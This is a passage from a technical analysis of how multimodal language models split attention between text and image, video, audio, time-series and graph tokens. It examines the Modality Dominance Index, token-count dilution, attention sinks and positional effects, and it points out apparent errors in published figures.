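where $\sigma$ is the image's share and the two vectors are the attention-weighted averages of the image values and the text values. Copying every image token equally raises $\sigma$ but leaves $\bar{v}_{\text{img}}$ as it was. Suppose one of ten video tokens shows the cup and all ten have the same logit. After ten copies of the whole set, the cup tokens still make up 10% of the video average. If only the wall repeats, so that there are 99 wall tokens and one cup token, the cup makes up 1%. Static scenes look more like the second case. An experiment that copies the whole input therefore misses one way in which redundancy can hide a detail.

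Removing tokens raises the attention weights of all the remaining tokens by the same factor, so pruning alone doesn't change the ratio between the weights of a text token and a surviving image token in the same head. *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference* (2026) derives this proportional increase but describes it as a disproportionate boost to text. Tokens with larger weights do gain more in absolute terms.

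*VisiPruner* (2025) gives an example of how lopsided the absolute gains can be. In one input, removing the visual attention sinks (tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their content) freed 5.3% of the attention, and text sinks in the system prompt gained 5.1%. A proportional split would produce this gain if the text sinks already held about 90% of the attention, which is possible for strong sinks. *VisiPruner* doesn't give their starting share, so a change in the logits could also have contributed.

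### Exact copies across heads

Wu and colleagues, though, average attention over heads and layers before computing the MDI, which is text's attention per token divided by that of the other tokens. The MDI can therefore behave differently from the same ratio in each individual head.

Consider a layer with two heads, one of which attends only to text and the other only to video. There are 10 text tokens and 30 video tokens.

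| | 30 video tokens | 90 video tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text share, averaged over the heads | 50% | 50% |
| Video share, averaged over the heads | 50% | 50% |
| Average text token | 5% | 5% |
| Average video token | 1.67% | 0.56% |
| Ratio | 3 | 9 |

When one head attends only to text and another only to video, each modality gets half of their combined attention, however many video tokens there are. Tripling the video tokens makes the video head spread the same total over three times as many tokens, so the ratio of attention per text token to attention per video token triples. In a single head that attends to both modalities, tripling the video tokens changes the shares but not this ratio.

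Most layers probably lie in between. If one head puts 80% of its attention on the video and another puts 20%, doubling the video tokens raises these shares to 89% and 33%, and their average from 50% to 61%. The ratio of attention per text token to attention per video token, computed from the averaged shares, rises by 27%, so text dominance increases by this measure even though the video gets more attention in total.

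A general rule covers all these cases. If $R$ is the averaged ratio, $r$ the number of copies, $\sigma$ the non-text share in each head and $\bar\sigma$ its average over heads, then with fixed logits

$$\frac{d \ln R}{d \ln r} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\sigma)}{\bar\sigma\,(1 - \bar\sigma)}$$

The right-hand side is 0 when all heads have the same non-text share, and 1 when every head attends to only one kind of token. Copying therefore never lowers the averaged ratio, and $r$ copies raise it at most $r$-fold. In Wu and colleagues' audio test, five copies raised it 5.8-fold, so something besides the token count must have changed.

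There is some reason to expect heads to specialize. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training pushes softmax towards putting nearly all its weight on a few tokens. In a small classification task where any one token was enough to determine the answer, different heads settled on different tokens. That task had no images or sound, so it doesn't show that heads in multimodal models specialize by type of input.

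A pruning experiment gives more direct evidence that one mixed head is a poor model of a whole layer. Jiang and colleagues kept only 9.9% of the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured the image's share of attention in layers 13 to 19, averaged over heads and text queries. With equal, fixed logits, a head that had split its attention evenly between image and non-image tokens would keep 18% of the image's original share. The measured share was 51–64% of the original. Random selection gave results in the same range, so the choice of tokens doesn't explain the difference. Specialized heads might explain it, because a head that had 99% of its attention on the image would still have 91% there after the pruning.

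Jiang and colleagues then added $\ln(N/k)$, about 2.3, to the logits of the $k$ tokens they had kept from the original $N$. If only the token count had changed, this would have restored the original share, but it brought the share back to 70–94%.

### Positions, later layers and training

Copies of a token occupy different positions, and position affects the logits. ALiBi, one of two common methods that Vasylenko and colleagues describe, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between two tokens. With a slope of 0.01 per position, an endless row of otherwise identical tokens has about as much influence as 100 tokens next to the query, so the share of a growing video would level off. The dispersion lemma doesn't apply because the logits have no lower limit. Tran and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the logit of the $j$-th key is $-2\ln j$ and the first key receives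 at least about 61% of the attention no matter how many keys follow.

The second method, RoPE, is more common in current models. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the logits stay bounded and the lemma still holds. But two copies of the same patch will usually have different logits, and the one nearer to the question may receive more attention.

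The copies are no longer identical after the first layer. Under the causal mask, the second copy can attend to the first but the first can't attend to the second, so they pass different vectors to the next layer. When video takes a larger share of attention, more of its content also enters the text tokens, which changes their queries in later layers. Veličković and colleagues expect dispersion in one layer to encourage it in the next. A dispersed head outputs something close to the average of all the values, which makes the tokens more alike and narrows the spread of logits. In current language models, residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, prevent a complete collapse. Wu and colleagues add that repeated tokens may disturb layer normalization, the step that rescales vectors between layers.

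Training on many long videos can offset some of this, because the model can learn a larger gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a text model with 120 million parameters in which each head could learn to rescale its logits according to position. The heads learned very different patterns, and a simple logarithmic rule fitted many of them poorly. An ordinary model has no parameter for this rescaling and would have to produce the effect through its queries and keys. The sizes of the learned matrices and of the vectors they multiply limit how far this can go, because they cap the spread of logits. Adaptive temperature and sparse attention avoid part of the problem by changing the softmax step.

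### New frames aren't copies

Unlike an exact copy, an extra frame can contain something that matches the query better than anything before it. Vasylenko and colleagues note that if logits vary like random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected distance between the highest and lowest grows as $2\tau\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Increasing the token count tenfold from 3,584 widens this distance from about 8.1 to 9.2 standard deviations, while adding only exact copies doesn't change it.

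One closely matching video token can change text dominance even when the sequence length and the number of video tokens stay the same. In the earlier example, all 20 video tokens had a logit of 0, each got 3.3% of the attention, and the ratio of text to video attention per token was 5. Suppose one of them shows the cup and has a logit of 3 instead. It gets 41% of the attention and the other 19 share 39%, so the video as a group gets just under 80% and the ratio falls to 2.6.

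Near-duplicates are closer to exact copies, but small differences between them can still affect attention. *ERA* (2026), a pruning method that merges similar tokens, treats a cluster's size as only a first approximation of its influence. For example, two tokens with logits of 0 and 2 have exponentials that add up to 8.4, while two copies of their average, each with a logit of 1, have exponentials that add up to only 5.4. Replacing slightly different frames with copies of an average frame therefore understates the attention the originals would get, and the error grows with the differences between their logits.

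## Which gets more attention in practice, the text or the other input?

In most of the models measured so far, a text token gets more attention than a token of any other kind. Total attention is split much more evenly between text and the other input, and either can get the larger share. Most of the evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who used the same method on images, video, audio, time series and graphs (networks of nodes and links).

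### How Wu and colleagues measured it

The study covered nine open-weight models. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Kimi-VL-A3B answered questions about images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that leaves out questions a model can answer from the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VideoLLaMA3-7B answered open-ended questions about YouTube videos from MMBench-Video. Qwen2-Audio-7B worked on recorded conversations from IEMOCAP, ChatTS-14B on synthetic time-series problems, and GraphGPT-7B on its own benchmark of graph instructions.

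Wu and colleagues measured attention separately in a model's first two, middle two and last two layers. For each token the model generated, they recorded its attention to every input token, averaged this over all heads in the two layers, and rescaled the input's weights to sum to 1, which leaves out any attention to the model's own earlier output. They then averaged over the generated tokens and the samples.

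Let $A_T$ and $A_O$ be the attention shares of the text and the other input, with $A_T + A_O = 1$, and let $|T|$ and $|O|$ be the numbers of tokens. The two indices are

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}, \qquad \text{AEI} = \frac{A_T}{|T|/(|T|+|O|)}$$

The MDI compares an average text token with an average non-text token, while the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) compares text's share of the attention with its share of the tokens. In VideoLLaMA3-7B's last two layers, text made up 0.65% of the tokens and received 49% of the attention. Its AEI was therefore 76, although attention was split almost evenly between text and non-text tokens. If text had received all the attention, the AEI would have been about 155.

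### Totals and averages side by side

The table gives the token counts, the share of attention that went to the non-text input, and the MDI for the last two layers. The three entries marked with an asterisk are doubtful.

| Model and input | Text tokens | Other tokens | Other input's share, first two layers | Middle two | Last two | MDI, last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image | 119 | 3,584* | 95% | 65% | 54% | 33.1 |
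| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image | 117 | 576 | 83% | 41% | 28% | 17.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B, image | 93 | 414 | 29% | 45% | 53% | 28.4* |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, video | 34 | 3,584* | 91% | 58% | 55% | 87.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 15 | 2,339 | 89% | 53% | 51% | 157.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, audio | 71 | 80 | 52% | 27% | 49% | 1.2 |
| ChatTS-14B, time series | 67 | 33 | 20% | 6% | 8% | 3.5 |
| GraphGPT-7B, graph | 597 | 25 | 19% | 19% | 14% | 0.2 |

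In the last two layers, text received more attention per token in seven of the eight rows but more total attention in only four, and in one of those four, audio, the totals were nearly equal. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image received 95% of the input attention at the start and still received 54% at the end, when the MDI was 33.

In GraphGPT, by contrast, text took 86% of the attention because there were 24 text tokens for every graph token, but each graph token received about five times as much attention as each text token. Wu and colleagues suggest that graph tokens are compact and dense in information. ChatTS is the only model in the table where text received more attention, both in total and per token, in all three layer groups. It had twice as many text tokens as time-series tokens, and in the last two layers each text token received 3.5 times as much attention as each time-series token.

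The MDI often rose with depth, but in the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL it peaked in the middle layers, at 55 and 92, and then fell to 26 and 24.

### Doubtful numbers

The token count for Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks wrong. It averages exactly 3,584.0 for both images and videos, but Wu and colleagues limited images to 1,280 squares of 28 × 28 pixels, which would make at most 1,280 tokens per image. The model's vectors have 3,584 entries, so the software may have counted vector entries instead of tokens. With 1,280 image tokens and the same shares, the MDI would be about 12 instead of 33, and the logit gap that text needs for an equal share would be 2.4 instead of the 3.4 calculated earlier. The total shares don't depend on the token count, so the 95% and 54% may well be right.

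Kimi-VL's reported MDI of 28.39 in the late layers doesn't match the average attention published for those layers, 0.70% per text token and 0.25% per image token. Those averages give a ratio of 2.8, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The reported early MDI of 2.27 doesn't match the published averages either, which give 8.5. According to these averages, the ratio fell with depth, from 8.5 in the early layers to 3.9 in the middle layers and 2.8 in the late layers.

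A third problem is that the main results show the AEI of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images falling from 14.2 in the first layers to 1.4 in the last, but calculating it from the shares and token counts gives a rise from 1.5 to 14.2. The two entries were most likely swapped, though Wu and colleagues comment on the fall.

The study also has no error bars, but it reports MDIs for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro twice, once in the main results and once as the baseline for a token-removal experiment. The two sets differ by 10–21% (17.4 and 15.6 in the last two layers, for example), so differences of that size between models mean little, and the audio model's MDI of 1.2 is effectively balanced. The MDI varies far more with the choice of benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an MDI of 524 on MVBench, a set of questions about short videos, which is six times its score on MMBench-Video.

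### Repeating the non-text tokens

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of token count by keeping the text constant and repeating the audio, time-series or graph tokens 5 and 10 times. The MDI rose in every layer group of all three models. In GraphGPT's last two layers, it rose from 0.20 to 1.35, so attention there shifted from favoring graph tokens to slightly favoring text tokens.

They conclude that the model's "relative focus on text grows disproportionately". That is true per token, but it's easy to read as a claim that text gained attention overall. The study doesn't give total shares for the repeated inputs, but the AEI and the token counts are enough to calculate them. With $r$ copies,

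$$A_T = \text{AEI} \times \frac{|T|}{|T| + r\,|O|}$$

The table shows the results for the last two layers, next to the same calculation from the MDI. All the shares are calculated, not measured.

| Input | Copies | Published MDI | Text's share, from AEI | Text's share, from MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 1 | 1.16 | 51% | 51% |
| | 5 | 6.73 | 65% | 54% |
| | 10 | 8.70 | 41% | 44% |
| Time series | 1 | 3.52 | 92% | 88% |
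| | 5 | 9.28 | 89% | 79% |
| | 10 | 16.25 | 88% | 77% |
| Graph | 1 | 0.20 | 86% | 83% |
| | 5 | 0.69 | 81% | 77% |
| | 10 | 1.35 | 81% | 77% |

The two calculations differ because the MDI uses attention per token averaged sample by sample, while the AEI uses average shares and average token counts for the whole dataset. Only the direction of change is reliable. In both columns, text's total share fell in five of the six comparisons with the original input, although text dominance increased on the index in all six.

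Text's total share of attention falls whenever the MDI grows by a smaller factor than the number of copies. This happened in 17 of the 18 comparisons with the original input across the three layer groups. The exception is audio with five copies in the last two layers, where the MDI grew 5.8-fold. The audio data are also the least reliable. The average input had about 123 audio tokens when the early and middle layers were measured, but 80 when the last layers were measured, and the answers were then about three times as long, so the last-layer figures probably come from a different set of samples. If the last layers also had 123 audio tokens, text's share calculated from the AEI would be 40%, 45% and 28%, which is lower but follows the same pattern.

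In the time-series results, the MDI rose because each time-series token received less attention. Going by the AEI, each one's share fell from 0.24% with one copy of the series to 0.04% with ten, while each text token's share fell slightly, from 1.4% to 1.3%. There were ten times as many time-series tokens, but their total share grew only from about 8% to 12%.

That total grew surprisingly little. The derivation for copied tokens implies that ten copies would have cut text's share from 92% to 55% in a single head with fixed logits. Heads that specialize in one kind of input would help explain why text's share stayed so much higher.

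### Is a high MDI a preference for text?

He, Liao and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Curse*, object that indices of this kind drift with the number of tokens. Writing the MDI as a product makes the objection clear:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T}{A_O} \times \frac{|O|}{|T|}$$

For VideoLLaMA3-7B's last two layers, the first factor is 0.96 and the second, the ratio of token counts, is 154. The second factor therefore accounts for nearly all of the study's most quoted number, 157.5. (The product of the two factors is 148, not 157.5, because of the averaging.) For ChatTS, the factors are 12 and 0.48. By MDI, VideoLLaMA3 is 45 times as text-dominated as ChatTS, although text got 49% of the attention in VideoLLaMA3 and 92% in ChatTS.

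He and colleagues demonstrate the drift by raising the resolution of images in Qwen2.5-VL from 112 × 112 to 896 × 896 pixels. At 28 × 28 pixels per token, that takes an image from 16 tokens to 1,024. If the image's total share of attention stayed the same, the MDI would rise 64-fold. But a cup that had filled one token would get as much attention as before, now spread over 64 tokens.

They call the resulting text dominance spurious, which I'd put more narrowly: it's misleading as a measure of preference.

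In a single head with fixed logits, adding copies of an image doesn't change the MDI, so the drift isn't purely arithmetic. The MDI rises only when the extra tokens attract less attention than their number would predict. This is a real property of the model, but a model can have it without favoring text.

Their alternative, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance (DSMD), groups inputs by token count and analyzes attention within each group, so it compares long inputs with other long inputs. It then combines the layers, using accuracy to give more weight to those behind correct predictions. On Qwen2.5-VL, this removed the runaway increase at high resolution, and the index reflected the point at which more pixels stopped helping. Grouping by image size has no effect for a model like LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 tokens for every image. The accuracy weights also make DSMD a less direct measure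 of where attention goes.

The MDI is still informative when the token counts stay fixed. VideoLLaMA3's inputs were nearly the same size in all three layer groups, so the rise in its MDI from 19 in the first two layers to 158 in the last two must come from the attention itself. Text's share of attention rose from 11% to 49% between those layers. The MDI also shows how little weight a single video token has, which matters when only one patch shows the answer.

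### One token can hold most of the text's share

Much of the attention to text may go to tokens outside the question. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured attention sinks in ten models that read images. In the seven models that use full attention in every layer, a single text token received 49–77% of the attention from the question's tokens. That token was the first in the prompt for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and a line break in the system prompt for InternVL3-8B.

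Wu and colleagues don't separate sinks from other text. If one sink held 50% of the input attention in LLaVA-1.5's last two layers, the other 116 text tokens would share 22%, less than the image's 28%. Excluding the sink would reduce text's attention per token, calculated from the totals, from 12 times the image's to about 4 times.

Images also have sinks. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where they were strongest, about four of some 3,300 image tokens received 66% of the attention within the image, so a typical image token got about a third of the average. Zhang and colleagues edited the keys of such tokens to stop them from acting as sinks. In the four full-attention models with strong image sinks, this shifted attention from image to text and raised the text sink's share by 10–21 percentage points, but accuracy changed by at most three points.

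The Gemma 4 models behave differently because most of their layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. The question often comes so late in the prompt that the text sink is outside its window, and a few image tokens act as the sink instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fit in the window, between a third and a half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text.

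In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) gave models four worked examples, each with an image and text, and measured attention per token from the end of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B favored text tokens in every layer, whereas Gemma-3-12B alternated between layers that favored text and layers that favored images. Sliding windows may also explain this alternation, since Gemma 3 mixes sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, but Wang and Li don't test whether the two patterns line up.

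### The balance changes with depth, task and word

Other studies also find that images tend to get less attention in deeper layers, but the size of the drop varies. Liu and Wu (2026) report that text-to-image attention in LLaVA-1.5 fell from 68% in the first layer to 7% by layer 4 and about 4% after layer 18. For the 7B version of the model, Wu and colleagues found 41% in the middle and 28% at the end. They rescaled their figures to exclude attention to earlier output, but that alone can't explain the gap, because the model would have to put about 86% of its attention on its own output to turn 4% into 28%. The studies may also differ in which tokens' attention they count and in how they treat attention sinks.

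*Look on Demand* gives a partial check on LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses many more image tokens than LLaVA-1.5. When the model produced the first token of its answer, text received more attention per token than the image, and the image received more attention in total only in the early layers.

Whether attention to the image declines with depth depends on the task. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found a decline on questions about three-dimensional scenes, but attention to the image stayed high through the middle and deep layers when the task was to read text in an image. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) examined VILA-U, a model that can both describe and generate images. The image's share of attention dropped sharply with depth when the model described a picture and stayed high when it generated one.

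The balance of attention also changes from word to word. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, gave four open-weight models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked for both answers in one response. Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it wrote the number. Attention to the model's own earlier words grew as the response got longer. An average over the whole answer, like the one used to compute the MDI, mixes the few words that depend on the image with many that don't.

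### Sound and video compared

Text also gets more attention than the other inputs in models that take audio and video together. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports higher attention to text tokens than to audio or video tokens, regardless of where the text appeared in the prompt. *Some Modalities Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that text received the overwhelming majority of the attention in the last layer of an audio-video model, so the researchers excluded text when they compared audio with video.

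Audio and video tokens don't get equal attention either. *Allocation Before Ranking* (2026) compared them in each of a model's 28 layers, using 30 clips with two questions each, one about the picture and one about the sound. Video got more attention per token in only 8.8% of the 1,680 comparisons, and in only 12.1% of those with a question about the picture. At the median, an audio token got about 2.6 times as much attention as a video token, if the published logarithms are natural ones. An MDI that pools all non-text tokens would hide this difference.

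### Which models can researchers measure?

All these measurements require access to a model's internal weights, so they cover only open-weight models. Companies that offer a model only through an online service don't normally share its attention weights, and the balance in those models could be different.

Even with open weights, attention is hard to measure on long inputs. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 100 billion attention weights, which take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing these weights, so researchers have to switch to a slower implementation that stores them. Wang and Li tried to include LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 in their study, but even the 7B and 8B versions ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor.

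Wu and colleagues shrank their videos to fit the hardware. VideoLLaMA3 received at most 90 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, and Qwen2.5-VL received frames of at most 100 × 140 pixels. Small print is illegible at that size, and some of the low attention per video token may be due to the lack of detail in the frames.

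## Is token count the cause of the imbalance?

Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance largely to attention dilution, in which a video or recording becomes many redundant tokens and attention spreads thinly over them. Their main evidence is that repeating non-text tokens raised the MDI. But this shows only the effect of lengthening one input. Video also differs from text in other ways, any of which could lower the attention to its tokens. Comparing the same content in different forms gives a better idea of how much token count matters.

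### One passage as speech, page and text

Park and colleagues took 40 reading-comprehension passages and gave each one to a model as synthetic speech, as a picture of a printed page, or as text, followed by the same multiple-choice question. They cut the speech off at 90 seconds and shortened the page and the text to match. Then they measured how much attention the prompt's text tokens paid to the passage at layer 2. (They didn't run the text version on Phi-4-multimodal, because that model uses extra weights for speech and images that plain text doesn't use.)

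| Model | Form | Tokens | Share of attention | Attention per token | Correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% | 32 |
| | Page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% | 31 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% | 29 |
| | Page | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% | 30 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% | 30 |
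| Phi-4-multimodal | Speech | 1,125 | 11.7% | 0.0104% | 30 |
| | Page | 1,792 | 10.6% | 0.0059% | 31 |

If only the count differed, the forms with more tokens would get more attention in total. In a single head where 318 tokens get 25.9% of the attention, 1,170 tokens would get about 56%, but the speech got 10.2%. On Qwen3-Omni, the page had almost as many tokens as the speech but got less than half as much attention, and the speech got more on all 40 passages. On Phi-4, the page had 59% more tokens than the speech but got slightly less attention. Illegible print doesn't explain the page's lower share, since the models answered about as many questions correctly from the page as from the other forms.

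Token count does explain some of the difference in attention per token. Suppose the passage grows from 318 to 1,170 tokens and the logits stay the same. If every head gives the passage the same share of its attention, attention per token falls by a factor of 1.7. If some heads attend only to the passage and the others ignore it, the passage's total share stays at 25.9% and attention per token falls by a factor of 3.7. Other mixtures of heads give factors between 1.7 and 3.7. The table compares this range with the measured gap.

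| Form compared with text | Measured gap per token | Gap that token count alone could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, Qwen3-Omni-30B | 9.2 | 1.7–3.7 |
| Page, Qwen3-Omni-30B | about 20 | 1.6–3.4 |
| Speech, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 7.5 | 2.5–7.1 |
| Page, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | about 10 | 1.9–4.5 |

For speech on the smaller model, token count could explain nearly the whole gap, because speech and text received almost the same total attention. On Qwen3-Omni, even the most generous estimate of the effect of token count leaves a factor of about 2.5 unexplained for speech and nearly 6 for the page. However, all of these numbers come from one early layer, and Wu and colleagues found the largest imbalances much deeper in most models.

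### Counts that point the other way

Park and colleagues also compared speech, images and video on Qwen3-Omni, using 100 items of each from separate benchmarks. At layer 2, the text tokens gave 16.2% of their attention to speech, 3.6% to images and 3.9% to video. The median token counts were 1,170 for speech, 286 for images and 1,728 for video, so video got about a quarter as much attention as speech despite having more tokens.

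Images and video fit the dilution account better. Video had six times as many tokens as images and received about the same total attention, so each video token got about a sixth as much. But the tasks also differed. The images came from exam questions and the videos showed short actions, and these tasks may not need the same attention.

The imbalance in ChatTS is harder to explain by token count. In Wu and colleagues' tests, its inputs had only about half as many time-series tokens as text tokens, so an excess of time-series tokens can't be the cause. If all tokens had received equal attention, text would have received 67% of the total, but it received between 80% and 94.5%, depending on the layers.

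In GraphGPT, a graph token got more attention than a text token, a reversal that Wu and colleagues attribute to the density of graph tokens. But text's total share of attention in the last two layers was similar in both models, at 86% in GraphGPT and 92% in ChatTS. GraphGPT's prompts had nine times as many text tokens as ChatTS's, so each token got a smaller part of that share, which could explain much of the reversal.

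### Keys in separate regions

According to some rival explanations, non-text tokens have lower logits than text tokens regardless of how many there are. If the gap in logits were constant, adding non-text tokens would raise their total attention but leave the ratio of attention per non-text token to attention per text token unchanged in each head. The experiments on keys, norms and training data described below don't test this because they don't vary the token count.

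The keys may be one source of such a gap. The same matrix produces the keys for all tokens, but image tokens come from an image encoder, while the queries were shaped mostly by training on text. *MaLoRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared image and text keys in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. At layer 1, the MMD between image and text keys was 0.57–0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. It was at most 0.09 between two subsets of image keys or two subsets of text keys.

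The text and image keys occupy different regions, but this doesn't establish that queries match the text keys better. The MMD doesn't include the queries, and two distant groups of keys can have equal dot products with the same query. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to bring the keys closer together. Afterward, attention from text tokens to the image was higher in most layers of LLaVA-1.5. They compared the result with the original model, so some of the increase could come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from the closer keys.

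An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the direction of a key matters. In four models, they replaced the keys of eight randomly chosen image tokens with the key of the text sink, and those tokens then got 91–97% of the attention within the image. When they used a random key of the same length instead, the tokens got at most 9%. The direction of the sink key can therefore draw most of the attention within an image, but the ordinary difference between image and text keys may have a much weaker effect.

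### Long vectors that turn slowly

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Bias*, focus on the norm, or length, of each token's vector. Most current language models have a pre-norm design: each layer computes an update from a rescaled copy of the vector and adds it to the original,

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F(\text{Norm}(h^{(l)}))$$

In a pre-norm transformer, each layer adds its output to its input without rescaling the sum, so the vectors' norms tend to grow with depth. Image encoders often use this design, and the vectors they output have much larger norms than the text embeddings they join.

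| Model | Average norm of image tokens | Average norm of text tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |
| Ovis 2.5 | 64.0 | 1.38 | 46 |

Each layer rescales the vector before computing the key, so the vector's length doesn't directly change a logit. But a longer vector is harder to turn. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. Li, Xue and colleagues argue that image tokens therefore adapt too slowly to match the relevant queries, which lowers the logits of the image tokens that matter.

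Their measurements partly support this. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, image tokens changed direction much less from layer to layer than text tokens did, and the difference was smaller in Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. Attention was also more balanced in Kimi-VL than in LLaVA-1.5, though the two have similar numbers of image tokens (414 and 576). Based on Wu and colleagues' averages, the average text token in the late layers received about 2.8 times as much attention as the average image token in Kimi-VL, and 17 times as much in LLaVA-1.5.

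Ovis 2.5 is an exception because its image and text vectors turn at about the same rate, even though the image vectors are 46 times as long. Vector length alone doesn't determine how quickly tokens adapt. Ovis builds its image tokens from a learned visual vocabulary, which may explain the difference. The theory also explains more about which image tokens get attention than about how much attention the whole image gets.

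### Training that rarely needs both inputs

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output of softmax. Two image tokens with logits of −2 and −1 get 27% and 73% of the attention when they are alone, the same as with logits of 1 and 2. But next to two text tokens with logits of 1 and 2, they get only 4.7% between them. In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) argue that training seldom corrects an offset like this between modalities, because few examples require a model to combine evidence from both. The offset must affect training to some extent, since a question about an image is text, but a model can learn to answer such questions without learning to weigh evidence in an image against evidence in text.

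An imbalance also appeared between languages. When Llama-3, a text-only model, read an English paragraph and a Chinese one, the English paragraph contributed more to the output of attention. Contribution here means the length of the combined value vectors, which isn't quite the same as attention share. Still, the result suggests that an imbalance can arise without an image encoder.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on text and image instructions. When each example contained only one kind, the imbalance hardly changed. When each prompt combined one of each and asked the model to answer both, the imbalance fell by 34%. Combining instructions in the same way reduced the imbalance between English and Chinese in Llama-3 fourfold. An image takes the same number of tokens in either arrangement, so token count can't explain the improvement, although the combined prompts were longer.

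### Attention sinks on the text side

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. Much of the surplus attention goes to sink tokens, whose value vectors are usually small and so add little to the output. In Zhang and colleagues' full-attention models with strong image sinks, those sinks received 29–77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3–16% of the magnitude of the attention output. *VisiPruner* also reports unusually small value vectors for image sinks.

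The language model seems to determine where sinks form. Image sinks took 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same image encoder but a different language model. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks at the start of the text and on image patches that often show only background. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that models that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements have sinks at the first token, at prompt tokens and at the markers around the audio and video.

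Counting such sinks as text inflates text's average, most of all when there is little text. If a single sink held 40 of the 49 percentage points that went to VideoLLaMA3's 15 or so text tokens in the last two layers, the ratio for the other 14 would be about 30 instead of roughly 150. (The 40 is an assumption, not a measurement.)

Attention sinks can't explain the whole imbalance. Park and colleagues measured only the attention to the passage, which excluded the system prompt, where the strongest text sink usually sits. On Qwen3-Omni, each token of the written passage still got 9.2 times as much attention as a speech token.

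Sinks in the text also limit how much attention text loses when non-text tokens multiply. A head with 99% of its attention on a text sink would still have 91% there if the number of other tokens grew tenfold. Text's total would therefore fall slowly while the average non-text token lost attention in other heads. The copying test showed this pattern, but it didn't measure sinks separately from the rest of the text.

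Researchers disagree about whether sinks take attention that an image would otherwise get. *SAGE* (2026) argues that they do, because all tokens compete for the same total attention. But when Zhang and colleagues removed image sinks, none of the freed attention went to the object the question was about. This result fits the view that sinks collect unused attention. Removing the text sink would test *SAGE*'s claim more directly.

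### Distance from the question

Position is the alternative explanation most closely tied to token count, because every extra token pushes earlier ones further from the question. According to *CoMemo* (2025), InternVL2 uses 256 tokens for an image at its standard setting and 1,792 with a high-resolution option, which puts the first image token about seven times as far from the end of the image sequence.

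Several papers argue that RoPE's rotations penalize distant tokens. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) cites an upper limit on the size of the dot product between a query and a key that are $t$ positions apart:

$$|\text{dot product}| \le C\,\bigl(|S_1| + |S_2| + \dots + |S_{d/2}|\bigr), \qquad S_j = e^{i\theta_1 t} + \dots + e^{i\theta_j t}$$

Here $C$ depends on the two vectors, $d$ is the number of entries in each, and each $\theta$ is the angle by which one pair of entries turns per position. The limit tends to shrink with distance, with some oscillation, and the paper concludes that attention to an image must decay as the answer gets longer. The limit doesn't prove this, because logits already below it need not shrink as it falls. It also applies to absolute values, so a strongly negative logit could rise towards zero. A longer answer also adds tokens that compete with the image for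 attention, so dilution would produce the same decline.

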